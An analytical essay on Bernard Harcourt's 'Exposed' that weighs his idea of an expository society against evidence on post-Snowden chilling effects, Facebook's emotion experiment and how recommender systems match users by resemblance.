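# Bernard Harcourt's "Exposed" (2015): the expository society and voluntary self-exposure online

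## The book and the three pictures of surveillance it rejects

*Exposed: Desire and Disobedience in the Digital Age* is a work of critical theory, social philosophy that studies power in order to resist it. Bernard E. Harcourt, its author, is a professor of law and political theory at Columbia University. He edited the French philosopher Michel Foucault's 1973 lectures on punishment. His own earlier work was mainly about policing and prisons, and includes *Against Prediction* (2007), a critique of forecasting crime from group averages. Harcourt (2015) argues that digital surveillance gets most of its data from things people like doing. He calls the result the expository society, in which people willingly exhibit themselves through digital devices while companies and agencies use the same devices to watch, profile and influence them.

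The book appeared in November 2015, a little over two years after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about mass surveillance to the press. One of the programmes he revealed, PRISM, gave the NSA access to data held by Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and other firms. Rainie and Madden reported in *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (2015) that by March 2015, 87% of Americans had heard of the surveillance programmes. Ignorance could no longer explain why people kept handing over so much personal information, so Harcourt looked for the explanation in what they gained by doing so.

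Harcourt's argument has four parts, which the legal scholar Antonio Pele summarises in *Le pouvoir à l’ère digitale* (2017). The first rejects three familiar pictures of surveillance: George Orwell's Big Brother, the surveillance state and the panopticon. The second replaces them with the image of a pavilion of mirrored glass and describes a way of profiling people by their resemblance to others. The third covers the dangers, above all the merging of state, economy and private life and the damage to the self. The fourth discusses forms of resistance.

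Liu (2020), in *The Expository Society*, cites Harcourt's view that sovereign power, surveillance and the management of security all still operate, and that an account of power today has to add exposure to them (89). Harcourt therefore does not claim that desire has replaced force. The publisher's summary of his book also acknowledges that some of us "give in ambivalently, despite our reservations". His reviewers disagreed mainly about how far these concessions qualify his thesis.

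### From spectacle to exhibition

Harcourt had sketched the idea in two papers the year before. Harcourt (2014), in *Digital Security in the Expository Society*, starts from an 1827 observation by Nicolaus Heinrich Julius, a professor in Berlin, that antiquity had discovered the architecture of spectacle and modern times had shifted to an architecture of surveillance. Foucault took this up in his 1973 lectures, where he described people placed side by side on a flat surface and watched from above by "a kind of universal eye". The French writer Guy Debord, however, had applied the word spectacle to his own time, which he called "the society of the spectacle". Harcourt thinks the digital age has moved past both spectacle and surveillance into a third condition, exhibition. He looks for its architecture in themed spaces of consumption, which are closer to a shopping mall than to an arena or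 a prison.

The other paper, Harcourt's *Governing, Exchanging, Securing* (2014), gives an economic reason for the sequence. Making anything public was expensive in the ancient world, so crowds gathered in one place to watch together. In the nineteenth century, watching and correcting individuals was expensive, and the search for cheaper ways to see them helped to produce new institutions of confinement. Today publicity costs nothing, and information has a price. Most people give theirs away, though Harcourt adds that in many cases "we are forced to", as when an airline's website makes customers type in their own details. Low cost explains how firms and agencies can collect so much data, but it doesn't explain why anyone wants to be seen, so the book's emphasis on desire has to fill that gap.

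### Big Brother

Harcourt gives Orwell a good deal of credit. According to Paul Bernal's review in Times Higher Education, Harcourt considers present-day surveillance in many ways worse and more all-encompassing than Big Brother's. But it lacks the rest of the totalitarian state in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, particularly its hostility to desire. Orwell's rulers try to stamp out sexuality, generosity and private attachment because people with strong feelings of their own are hard to govern. Digital firms, Pele explains, instead encourage people to display their preferences through likes, comments and photographs. They do so for commercial reasons. A review in The Intercept (2016) notes that Facebook, Google, Amazon and similar companies have built their business on users enjoying themselves. In Harcourt's account, the passions that Big Brother crushes now "render us virtually transparent" (47).

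The contrast slightly oversimplifies Orwell, whose Party also stirs up passion. The Two Minutes Hate is an organised outburst against enemies the Party selects. Orwell did not anticipate a system that lets people choose their own attachments and makes money from the record of them. This narrower difference is enough for Harcourt's argument, because someone who expects control to look like repression will probably miss it when it comes as a service they like.

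### The surveillance state

Pele reports that Harcourt finds the second picture both among defenders of American policy after the attacks of September 2001, who wanted the state to use every means of surveillance it had, and among critics who saw a state acting against its own citizens. The Obama administration took a position between them, presenting surveillance as a form of protection, subject to cost-benefit analysis.

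Harcourt accepts that the ambition behind the phrase is old and real. In 1749 a Frenchman named Guillauté proposed to the king a filing machine that clerks would use to store and retrieve information on the whole realm. Nobody built it. Eric Laursen, a friend of Harcourt's, describes in a review also titled *Exposed* how the book sets an engraving of this scheme beside an NSA slide of XKeyscore, a search tool that reportedly took in some 41 billion records in one month of 2012. The two images look eerily alike. But today's analyst may work for a private consultancy, on a telecoms company's premises, searching "data provided willingly by enthusiastic users of social media".

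Harcourt concludes that people face what he calls a tentacular oligarchy, a combination of intelligence agencies, technology firms, telecoms, retailers and finance. He says it is "neither really a state" nor an enterprise whose core activity is surveillance (62). According to The Intercept, he illustrates the reach of the private side by citing the journalist Glenn Greenwald's claim that 70% of the US national intelligence budget goes to the private sector.

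The 70% figure dates to June 2007, when Shorrock published *The Corporate Takeover of U.S. Intelligence* (2007) in the magazine Salon. He later explained in *Spies for Hire* (2013) that his evidence was a pie chart in a presentation by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Until then, his best estimate had been 50%. Waterman (2007) wrote more cautiously in *Unveiling US Intel Spending And Contractors* that the private share "could rise as high as 70 percent". The Office then said that bar graphs in the same presentation rested on a "small, anecdotal sample" and could not yield a breakdown of the budget, a statement quoted in FAS's *ODNI Dismisses Inadvertent Release of Intel Budget Data*. That statement was about the bar graphs, not the pie chart, and the government neither confirmed nor denied the 70% figure.

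So the figure is an estimate from a single slide, and it was eight years old when *Exposed* came out. Shorrock wrote in 2013 that he saw no reason to think the share had changed, but that is an assumption. Even a correct figure would measure spending on contractors, not who is in charge, since an agency can pay contractors to do most of its work and still decide what that work is.

The movement of data is better evidence, and Harcourt had already described it in *Governing, Exchanging, Securing*. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it offered a gigabyte of free storage, and in return users let it scan their mail to target advertising. Google also scanned messages from people without Gmail accounts, who had not agreed to this. It therefore held a large store of correspondence gathered for commercial reasons. PRISM then gave the NSA access to the data held by Google and the other participating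 firms for about $20 million a year, a small sum for that much access. The state did not have to build its own system for collecting the data because advertisers had already paid for one that consumers supplied with their data.

ZunZuneo, another case from the same paper, reverses the roles. In 2009 officials at the US Agency for International Development obtained half a million Cuban mobile-phone numbers, which an employee of Cuba's state phone company had secretly passed on. The officials and a Washington contractor used the numbers to start a text-message service modelled on Twitter. They planned to send football news, music and hurricane updates at first, then add political messages that might bring crowds into the streets once there were enough subscribers. Front companies and mock advertisements concealed the American role. In March 2011 the service had about 40,000 subscribers, none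 of whom knew who ran it, and a contractor analysed more than 700 of their replies for political leanings. The service closed in mid-2012 when the money ran out.

ZunZuneo fits Harcourt's account of pleasure well, because a government used sports results to attract people and look for dissent among them. It fits the claim about the state less well. Private companies did much of the work, but a government agency set the aim, paid for the project and hid its involvement. "Not only a state" fairly describes both this case and PRISM, but "neither really a state" goes further than either case supports.

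### The panopticon

Jeremy Bentham's panopticon is a prison in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell, but no inmate can tell whether the guard is looking. Foucault argued that an inmate who might be watched at any moment has to behave as if he were always watched. In time the inmate supervises himself, and it hardly matters whether anyone is in the tower. Foucault saw this as the general pattern of disciplinary power, which trains people in schools, barracks and factories as well as in prisons.

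Harcourt grants that the panopticon captured something about the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but he objects that for it to work, "the watching gaze must be internalized, not ignored" (92), and he thinks people online mostly ignore it. In a phrase Liu quotes, he instead describes the watcher as an "oligarchical voyeur taking advantage of our exhibitionism" (90).

This can be tested, at least roughly. If people ignore the gaze, news that someone is watching should barely change their behaviour. The Snowden disclosures came close to a natural experiment, and afterwards a sizeable minority of Americans reported changing what they did, while most reported no change. Rainie and Madden found that 25% of those who had heard of the programmes had changed their use of technology in some way. In response to their more detailed questions, which Schneier reproduced in *Survey of Americans' Privacy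 Habits Post-Snowden*, 34% said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, and 13% said they had avoided certain terms online.

Surveys depend on memory and candour. Jon Penney, who began his research as a doctoral student at Oxford, looked at page views in a study that came out in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2016. He took 48 English Wikipedia articles matching terms that the US Department of Homeland Security lists under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and followed their traffic for 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles drew more than 81 million views in that time. After June 2013 the monthly average fell from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. (Penney puts the drop at 19.5%; his two averages give 19.0%.)

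A fall in the average might only reflect a trend that was already under way, so Penney also fitted a segmented regression:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{time} + \beta_2\,\text{intervention} + \beta_3\,\text{postslope} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the total number of views in month $t$, $\beta_0$ is the starting level, and $\beta_1$ is the monthly trend before the disclosures. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the immediate change in views in June 2013, and $\beta_3$ is the change in trend afterwards. With all the data included, views immediately dropped by 995,085, over 30% of the May total, and the trend did not change significantly. November 2012 and July 2014 were outliers because fighting in Gaza led more people to read the article on Hamas. Without the Hamas data, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, just under 25%, and the trend changed from a monthly rise of 41,421 views to a monthly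 fall of 26,092.

The sudden drop appears in both versions, so it is the firmer result. The lasting decline depends on leaving out the Hamas article, whose second spike falls almost at the end of the series and tilts the later trend upwards. Penney had no true control group because the disclosures reached everyone at once, so he used other sets of Wikipedia articles for comparison. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the break. When he asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint.

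Other researchers have found changes in the same direction. In its literature review, *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, cites Marthews and Tucker's finding that Google searches for sensitive terms fell significantly across 41 countries after June 2013. Rosso and colleagues find that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that does not track its users, rose at the same time. This second result is ambiguous as evidence for the panopticon, because someone who changes search engine has noticed the surveillance but is avoiding it, and may go on searching for the same things.

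Festic and colleagues also ran the best-controlled test so far. Over six weeks in 2023, they sent 19 prompts to 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, and each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned the tracking of personal data. For example, one control article reported a new abortion ban in US states, and the tracking version described women deleting period-tracking apps for fear of how the data might be used. Reading about tracking lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion online by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. It also cut the odds that they felt comfortable searching for information by 13%, and the odds that they would disclose something personal by 23%.

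These effects are small, and they concern how comfortable people felt more than what they did. People who received more of the tracking articles over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than those who received fewer, but most participants received a similar number, so this comparison is weak evidence. It matters more for Harcourt that participants already tended to feel watched without being reminded of tracking. When asked whether they felt watched online, they averaged 3.69 out of 5 after the control articles and 3.77 after the tracking articles.

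Some of the panopticon's effect therefore survives. It is strongest where a topic could attract official suspicion, and it seems to depend on who is watching. In the hypothetical situations tested in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, government surveillance and legal notices addressed to people personally were consistently the strongest deterrents. This fits poorly with the picture of a tentacular oligarchy, in which the state is one arm among many. But companies can chill behaviour too. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to Penney's later book, cites a survey of more than 2,200 American social media users in which 42% said they had changed what they did on Facebook after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested users' data.

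This evidence counts against the word "ignored", at least for sensitive subjects. It weakens Harcourt's larger point much less, because a fear that makes people hold back cannot explain why they publish so much. The studies also cannot settle how deeply people have internalised surveillance. They detect a change when something reminds people of surveillance, but Foucault's prisoner needs no reminder. Someone who had fully internalised the watcher would have avoided the risky search both before and after June 2013, and so would not show up in Penney's drop. Penney now suspects an effect of this kind. In an interview reported in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), he said that the sense of surveillance is shaping "the baseline of how we live", a claim that before-and-after comparisons are badly suited to testing.

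## How the wish to be seen produces exposure: the mirrored glass pavilion

Harcourt replaces the panopticon with a mirrored glass pavilion, whose visitors enjoy looking at others and letting others look at them. The pavilion, *Hedge Two-Way Mirror Walkabout*, was made by the American artist Dan Graham and the Swiss landscape architect Günther Vogt, and stood on the roof of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York from April to November 2014. Domus (2014), an architecture magazine, describes an S-shaped curve of mirrored glass between two parallel ivy hedgerows, on bright green artificial turf. The roof had Central Park on one side and the towers of midtown Manhattan on the other.

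Two-way mirrored glass reflects part of the light and lets the rest through, so someone on the brighter side sees mostly a reflection, while someone on the dimmer side sees through. Outdoors, the light on both sides is similar, so visitors on each side see their own reflections laid over the strangers beyond the glass. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Roof Garden Commission* describes the effect as turning observers into performers, whose reflections make them acutely aware that they are looking.

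Harcourt sees online life in the same terms. People on a social network look at one another, and each gets back an image of herself in the replies and likes. In the pavilion, as Liu quotes him, we "expose ourselves to virtually everyone, at every moment, and simultaneously watch others" (110). The attention "reminds us that we are living, present, seen, clicked on, liked" (110). An inmate of the panopticon, by contrast, cannot see the guard, walls hide the other prisoners from him, and nothing shows him an image of himself.

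The pavilion is a less useful metaphor for what stays hidden. Graham took his material from office towers, whose mirrored cladding, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, reflects the world around it and shields what happens inside. By day, people in the street see themselves, while people in the dimmer offices look out at them unobserved. On the museum roof, a visitor could walk round to the other side of the glass, and her reflection disappeared when she left. A social network keeps a record of what its users reveal, and they cannot see what the company sees. The pavilion therefore describes how users see one another, but the company sees them as office workers see the street, a relation still as one-sided as the panopticon's.

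Graham had a gentler aim for the work, which he called "a metaphor for the city as a labyrinth" in Sculpture Nature's *Dan Graham and Günther Vogt atop the MET in New York* (2015). He wanted children to play there and adults to relax and look at the treetops. In Harcourt's less restful picture, people online expose themselves, in words that Liu quotes, "so freely and passionately and anxiously" (92).

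### Desire as an arrangement

Harcourt turns to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, to explain why people want to enter the pavilion. Deleuze and Guattari thought that people desire an arrangement. This differs from the usual view, in which we desire something we lack and stop desiring it once we have it. *Les nouvelles servitudes*, Chemillier's 2020 review of the French edition of *Exposed*, describes the arrangement as a combination of sensations, experiences, pleasures and symbols. Deleuze and Guattari speak of "desiring machines" because desire works by connecting to other things, as one machine plugs into another.

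A phone owner, for example, wants the whole circuit of hearing the buzz, glancing at the screen, seeing a friend's name, feeling a moment of pleasure, and replying. No single message satisfies her for good, and the next notification starts the circuit again. This helps explain why people check their phones when they aren't expecting anything.

Deleuze and Guattari also argued that people can come to desire their own repression, as they tried to understand how masses of people could desire fascism. Pele notes that Harcourt therefore gives up the idea of "false consciousness", in which people accept domination because they misunderstand their own interests. A user may know that her phone tracks her and still want the phone. Harcourt writes that the technologies that make surveillance easier "are the very technologies we crave" (228).

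But people can want something that brings surveillance with it without wanting the surveillance. People who post photographs plainly want their friends to look, but it doesn't follow that they want advertisers to. Harcourt can explain why people supply their data without claiming that they want to be watched in this way, because the services they enjoy also track them. This explanation leaves open whether they would choose the pleasure without the tracking if they could.

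Harcourt's preferred literary comparison is soma, the drug that keeps people content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The comparison fits users' dependence on social networks, but soma makes people passive, and a social network needs its users to keep producing.

The French researcher Thibault Le Texier called Harcourt's reliance on *Anti-Oedipus*, rather than on Freud or Carl Jung, superficial. Harcourt (2020), in *Re. Thibault Le Texier*, replied that many scholars would have serious reservations about invoking either of them today. Le Texier then replaced Jung with Erich Fromm, and Harcourt took the switch as a sign that the objection was weak. Fromm is a better suggestion, since his *Escape from Freedom* (1941) is about why people submitted to fascism. Still, none of these theorists can show how much of what people do online comes from desire and how much from habit or convenience.

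### What happens to a photograph

Suppose a woman wants her friends to see that she had a happy birthday. She takes several photographs of the dinner, discards the ones where she looks tired, brightens the best one, tags two friends and posts it. Likes arrive within minutes, and she keeps opening the app to see who sent them.

Besides the picture, the company can store the time, the phone's location, the names of the tagged friends, who responded, and how often she came back to look. It can use this record to choose advertisements and posts for her and for people who behave like her. A government agency may also obtain the record, as the NSA did through PRISM. Data brokers, firms that trade in personal information, assemble their own profiles from many sources. Pele cites Harcourt's example of Acxiom, which reportedly held more than 1,500 pieces of data on each of 500 million consumers (204).

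The woman's wish to be seen explains the photograph and her repeated visits, but not the location record or the advertising profile, which she never set out to show anyone. According to one report that Harcourt cites, the world produced 2.5 exabytes (2.5 billion gigabytes) of data a day in 2012, and the amount was doubling every 40 months (132). He attributes about two-thirds of the data to consumers (137). In Pele's summary, they generate it "gratuitement et involontairement" (free of charge and involuntarily). "Involuntarily" fits awkwardly in an account of willing exposure, but it accurately describes most of what the company stores. Some data on the market has nothing to do with display, such as a list of rape victims that Harcourt mentions, priced at $79 per thousand names (199).

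### The six features

Foucault used the panopticon to work out the general features of disciplinary power, and Harcourt does the same with the pavilion. Pele lists six features.

Virtual transparency means that people become visible through their entertainment and desires, in the detail that large-scale data analysis allows. Chemillier points out that it leaves room for deliberate distortion. The birthday photograph flatters the woman, though its time and location are accurate. Virtual seduction is the attraction of the devices and services that lead people to expose themselves. Harcourt's example is the Apple Watch, which people desire and which also records their heart rate and location. Opacity means that companies hide their purposes or disclose them only in part, so users more easily forget that they are targets for advertising. Facebook's secret experiment on its users' emotions, described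 below, is a clear example.

Virtual authenticity is the promise that people can discover and express their true selves online, for example by filling in a profile with their home town, relationships and favourite music. Digital narratives are the running stories and opinions from which people build an identity. Someone who posts about marathon training for a year becomes a runner to her friends, and probably to herself. In a digital confession, a person reveals something about herself in the hope of recognition, for example by posting a selfie from a hospital bed. Chemillier thinks people confess constantly online, but that these confessions are lighter than older kinds because people can present the self they would like to be.

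These features overlap a good deal. The hospital selfie could illustrate authenticity, narrative or confession equally well. Opacity is the only one of the six that directly concerns what the companies hold back, so the argument about power depends mostly on it. Harcourt thinks the six together lead people to believe they can know everything, including themselves, and to forget that others are constantly locating, watching and remaking them (131). "Forget" is probably too strong, since the Swiss internet users in Festic and colleagues' study tended to feel watched even without a reminder.

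### Facebook's experiment on emotion

Harcourt also uses an experiment, run from 11 to 18 January 2012, in which Facebook changed what people saw to measure the effect on what they wrote. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. For some users, Facebook hid positive posts from the News Feed. Each post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden at each viewing, depending on the user. For others, Facebook hid negative posts in the same way. For control groups, it hid a matching share of posts at random. The hidden posts stayed visible on friends' own pages.

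When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The paper expresses the size of these changes as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation:

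$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. The two falls each had a $d$ of 0.02, a tenth of that. If the scores followed a normal curve, a random user who saw fewer positive posts would have been less positive than a random control user about 50.6% of the time, where no effect at all would give 50%. For the two rises the paper gives 0.001 and 0.008. (The 0.001 is probably a misprint for 0.01. With two equal groups totalling $N$ people, $d \approx 2t/\sqrt{N}$, where $t$ is the test statistic. This reproduces the other three values but gives 0.01 here.)

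Words are also an imperfect guide to feelings. Someone whose friends seem subdued may decide that it's a bad moment to boast, or a good one to complain, without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that mimicry alone cannot explain why the opposite emotion rose, but a change in what seems appropriate could explain it. They also point out that across a site as large as Facebook, tiny effects add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day, though this doesn't mean that anyone's mood changed much. But the experiment lasted only a week and only removed posts, so the effect of selecting posts for years could be larger.

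Removing posts also affected how much people wrote. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their controls, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. This supports Harcourt's argument more than the result about mood does, because it suggests that cheerful posts from friends keep people supplying data.

Other research gives good reason to believe in emotional contagion itself. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain changed the emotional tone of Facebook users' posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. The literature review in *Digital emotional regulation paradox* (2025) reports that later studies have replicated the Facebook effect on other platforms. But Coviello and colleagues' result is about friends influencing one another, whereas a platform's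 power lies in choosing which friends' posts people see.

Facebook's experiment showed that it could make this choice without its users noticing, so the experiment is better evidence for opacity than for control over feeling. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research. But he was concerned that it might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out.

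### Mortification and the steel mesh

Harcourt thinks exposure also damages the self, and he describes the damage with the sociologist Erving Goffman's phrase "mortification of the self". Goffman used the phrase in *Asylums* (1961), his study of closed institutions such as mental hospitals, prisons, barracks and monasteries. Newcomers to these places lose their own clothes, their privacy and control of their time, and with them much of what made them individuals. In Pele's account, the institution first humiliates inmates and then remakes them. Inmates adapt by withdrawing, resisting, immersing themselves in institutional life or adopting the institution's outlook, and they form groups.

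Harcourt argues that people lose their private space online and grow used to companies treating them as targets. Some resist, and others say they have nothing to hide. He describes "a feeling that one has no control over one's self" (219), and thinks that in the end people "no longer resist the virtual transparency of digital life" (233).

Social networks differ from many of Goffman's institutions in that people join freely and can log off. The difference is not complete, because Goffman's examples include monks, who enter monasteries by choice and may welcome the humbling. Pele notes that some people now try to escape digital life at meditation retreats, which also resemble Goffman's institutions. A more serious difference is that inmates lose the means of presenting themselves, while users of a social network gain new ones.

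The comparison works best for records. Hospital staff keep a file on a patient, including facts he would rather hide, and they may trust it over anything he tells them. A lender or insurer can treat a person's digital double, the profile built from their recorded data, much as the staff treat the file. Harcourt argues that such doubles have profound effects on people's offline selves (232). But the harm here comes from the lender's power to refuse a loan, and it would be the same if the person had never enjoyed posting anything.

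Harcourt next asks how a society that seems so open can also hold more than two million prisoners, including one in nine Black American men aged 20 to 34 (235). He borrows an image from the sociologist Max Weber, who described life under capitalism as a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*. The phrase is familiar in English as "iron cage", but it means a shell as hard as steel. Unlike a cage, a shell fits the body and shapes it. Harcourt's version, the steel mesh, is a straitjacket of modern fabric like Teflon or Kevlar. It represents how digital transparency and the surveillance of offenders reinforce each other (249–250).

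Harcourt makes this comparison several times: "The Apple Watch begins to function as the ankle bracelet" that a parolee wears. "Free or supervised," he adds, "we are permanently surveilled."

Astra Taylor, a writer and film-maker who reviewed the book for The Intercept, accepts that the parolee's bracelet and the watch collect similar data, but objects that their wearers' experiences "could not be more different". If a parolee breaks his curfew, the bracelet can alert an officer who can start sending him back to prison, whereas a watch owner who takes the same walk gets a step count. Taylor also mentions workers whose employers track their every movement, and welfare recipients whose purchases a social worker inspects. Their situation is closer to the parolee's, because someone with power over them is reading the record.

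Taylor is right about this, and Harcourt's own prison figures support her. If imprisonment falls so heavily on young Black men, "we" is a misleading word for the people under surveillance. His comparison does hold for what the devices can do. Both can record where someone goes all day, and Apple was one of the firms whose data the NSA could reach through PRISM. Data that people generate for pleasure can reach an authority that can punish them. The watch would become much more like the bracelet if an employer or insurer read its data and penalised the wearer for taking it off.

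## How profiling by resemblance works: doppelgänger logic

Photographs, likes and heart rates are valuable to a company mainly when it can use them to predict what someone will do next. One method, which Harcourt calls doppelgänger logic, is to find a person whose recorded behaviour closely matches a customer's, then use what that person did to predict and shape what the customer does. In German folklore a doppelgänger is someone's double, and Chemillier notes the word's sinister overtones.

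### Three ways of using data

Harcourt contrasts this logic with two others. The first, the actuarial method, predicts a person's behaviour from the average of a group that shares a few of their traits. The criminologist Ernest Burgess developed the first statistical tool for predicting parole outcomes in Illinois in the 1920s, according to Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026). An official using such a tool might look up a prisoner's age, offence and previous convictions, and see how often earlier parolees with the same traits had broken their parole.

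Large-scale statistical analysis has a different purpose. Pele describes it as gathering and processing ever more data to improve decisions and check whether the means chosen achieved their ends. For example, a health agency might send two versions of a vaccination reminder and count the responses to each to find out which works better. It needn't know anything about a particular patient to do this.

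Matching goes back to the individual. Pele reports Harcourt's claim that it is less a search for causes than for resemblances and "perfect matches" (162–163). Netflix can recommend a film without knowing why anyone likes it. But a parole table also records only that certain traits and outcomes go together, so the absence of causes doesn't distinguish matching from the actuarial method. It does distinguish matching from the work of the health agency, which has to know whether its letter caused more people to turn up. Companies need causes for questions like that too, which is why Facebook used control groups when it tested the effect of hiding posts.

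Harcourt also discusses the case of Martin Guerre, which Pele describes as a counter-example. In sixteenth-century France, as the historian Finlay recounts, Arnaud du Tilh posed as Martin Guerre for over three years. He gained a wife and property and fathered a child before the real husband exposed him. The contrast is presumably that Guerre's family needed to know whether this was the man himself or only someone like him, whereas Netflix only needs to find people with similar viewing histories, even if they are strangers to the customer.

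### A film recommendation, step by step

Harcourt's standard example is Netflix's suggestions. The basic technique is collaborative filtering, which recommends things to one person based on other people's choices. It needs data that a computer can easily compare, such as star ratings and likes, which can go straight into a table. Harcourt cites one estimate that about 85% of data was unstructured, a category that includes photographs and speech.

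Suppose three people have rated films from 1 to 5, and Ana hasn't seen the fourth:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Cara | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

A common measure of resemblance is cosine similarity. It treats each person's ratings as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i r_{a,i}\, r_{b,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_{a,i}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i r_{b,i}^2}}$$

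Here $r_{a,i}$ is person $a$'s rating of film $i$, and the sums cover the films that both people have rated. Since no rating is negative, the result lies between 0 and 1. For Ana and Ben it is

$$\frac{5\times4 + 1\times1 + 4\times5}{\sqrt{42}\,\sqrt{42}} = \frac{41}{42} \approx 0.98,$$

and for Ana and Cara it is

$$\frac{5\times1 + 1\times5 + 4\times2}{\sqrt{42}\,\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.51.$$

Ben is Ana's nearest double. If the system copies his rating, it predicts that she will give the fourth film a 5. If it averages Ben's and Cara's ratings, weighted by similarity, it predicts about 3.6. A plain average, which doesn't account for resemblance, gives 3.

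Cara's similarity score of 0.51 is misleadingly high, because all the ratings are positive numbers, so the arrows point in roughly the same direction. Many systems therefore subtract each person's average first. On the three shared films, Ana's ratings are then 1.67 above her average, 2.33 below it and 0.67 above it. Cara's are the exact reverse, at 1.67 below her average, 2.33 above it and 0.67 below it. Cara's similarity to Ana becomes −1, and Ben's falls to 0.88. A perfect opposite is as useful for prediction as a double, so Cara's dislike of the fourth film now counts as evidence that Ana will enjoy it, and the weighted prediction rises to 5.

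Now suppose the system recommends any film with a predicted rating of 4 or more. Ana watches the fourth film and gives it a 5, which raises her raw similarity to Ben slightly, to 0.985. She then finds a fifth film by herself and rates it 4. Ben hasn't seen it, so the system predicts a 4 for him and recommends it. Each person's ratings now shape what the other sees. Harcourt is describing this mutual influence when he writes, as Liu quotes him, that matching is "not just feedback, but feed forward" (145). He compares it to a Möbius strip, a loop with only one side, on which nobody is simply the leader or the follower.

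According to Pele, Harcourt thinks this process forms the desires of everyone in it (145–146). The example supports the weaker claim that it shapes what people see. Ana might have found the fourth film anyway, or hated it. The process also affects the system's records. If the system had used the plain average, it would have predicted a 3 and hidden the film, and there would be no record that Ana loved it. Over time, the records come to reflect what the system showed people earlier as well as their tastes.

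### Doubles and groups

Kohl points out in *The Pixelated Person* (2021) that trying to predict what people will buy, how they will vote or whether they will reoffend is not inherently new. The prediction about Ana still comes from other people's behaviour. A nearest double is a group of one, and a designer can enlarge that group to fifty similar people, or to everybody, in which case the prediction is the general average. Few designers would rely on one double, since Ben may have pressed the wrong button or let his children use his account.

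Many recommenders don't look for doubles at all. Matrix factorisation, which became well known through a competition that Netflix ran from 2006 to 2009, describes each viewer by a short list of numbers called factors, and each film by a corresponding list. With a single factor, the predicted rating is

$$\hat{r}_{u,i} = m_u + p_u\, q_i$$

where $m_u$ is the viewer's average rating, $p_u$ is the viewer's position on the factor and $q_i$ is the film's. If Ana stands at 1 and Cara at −1, and the first three films score 1.67, −2.33 and 0.67, the formula reproduces both women's ratings exactly. Ben fits roughly at 0.88. The score for the fourth film that best fits Ben's and Cara's ratings is about 1.76, so the prediction for Ana is 3.33 + 1.76, just over the top of the scale.

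Nobody tells the software what the factor means, but the factor works much like a group, with Ana and Ben on one side and Cara on the other. Netflix's competition ended six years before *Exposed* came out, so the idea of one double per person was already a simplification. Many current systems use neural networks, which turn a person's recent actions into a longer list of numbers and estimate what she will do next. Those numbers also come from patterns that many users share.

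Harcourt's 2014 paper describes more varied uses of consumer data than the book's single logic suggests. It lists several, including sorting behaviour into "predetermined categories", clustering people by hobby, and inferring that someone who buys a cocktail shaker may want martini glasses. The first two sort people into groups, while the third links products and doesn't require a double of the buyer.

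A recommender therefore differs from the parole table largely in degree. The table used a few traits and large groups, while a recommender can use thousands of recorded actions and revise its guess after every click. Kohl and Eisler, in *Data-Driven Personalisation in Markets, Politics and Law*, refer to insights into "the individual or micro-groups", which is about right because the groups are much smaller but still exist.

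The loop is also less distinctive than Harcourt suggests. Police who watch a neighbourhood closely because its residents score as high-risk will record more offences there, which will raise the scores further, in the same sort of loop that a recommender completes in minutes. Third Bit attributes the gap in recorded reoffending rates between Black and white people in Broward County, Florida, to differences in enforcement.

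Parole tables and recommenders differ in kind in how they form groups. Someone chose the categories in a parole table and could name them, so a prisoner could argue that a category was unfair or that he didn't belong in it. A recommender works out a fresh set of neighbours for each person, from patterns that nobody chose and that its engineers may be unable to describe. Ana can hardly object to being compared with Ben if she has never heard of him. The aims also differ, since a parole board predicts to make a decision about the prisoner, while a recommender predicts to show the customer something she will want. Pele links this to Foucault's view that neoliberal power may work on people's surroundings instead of on the people themselves.

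When the authorities adopt matching, they again sort people into groups. Sommerer, writing about the presumption of innocence, describes profiling that uses pattern matching to decide whether someone belongs to a risk group. A closer match doesn't answer the old objection to such profiling, which Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, formulates as the intuition that showing something is "true of many people just like you" is very different from showing that it is true of you.

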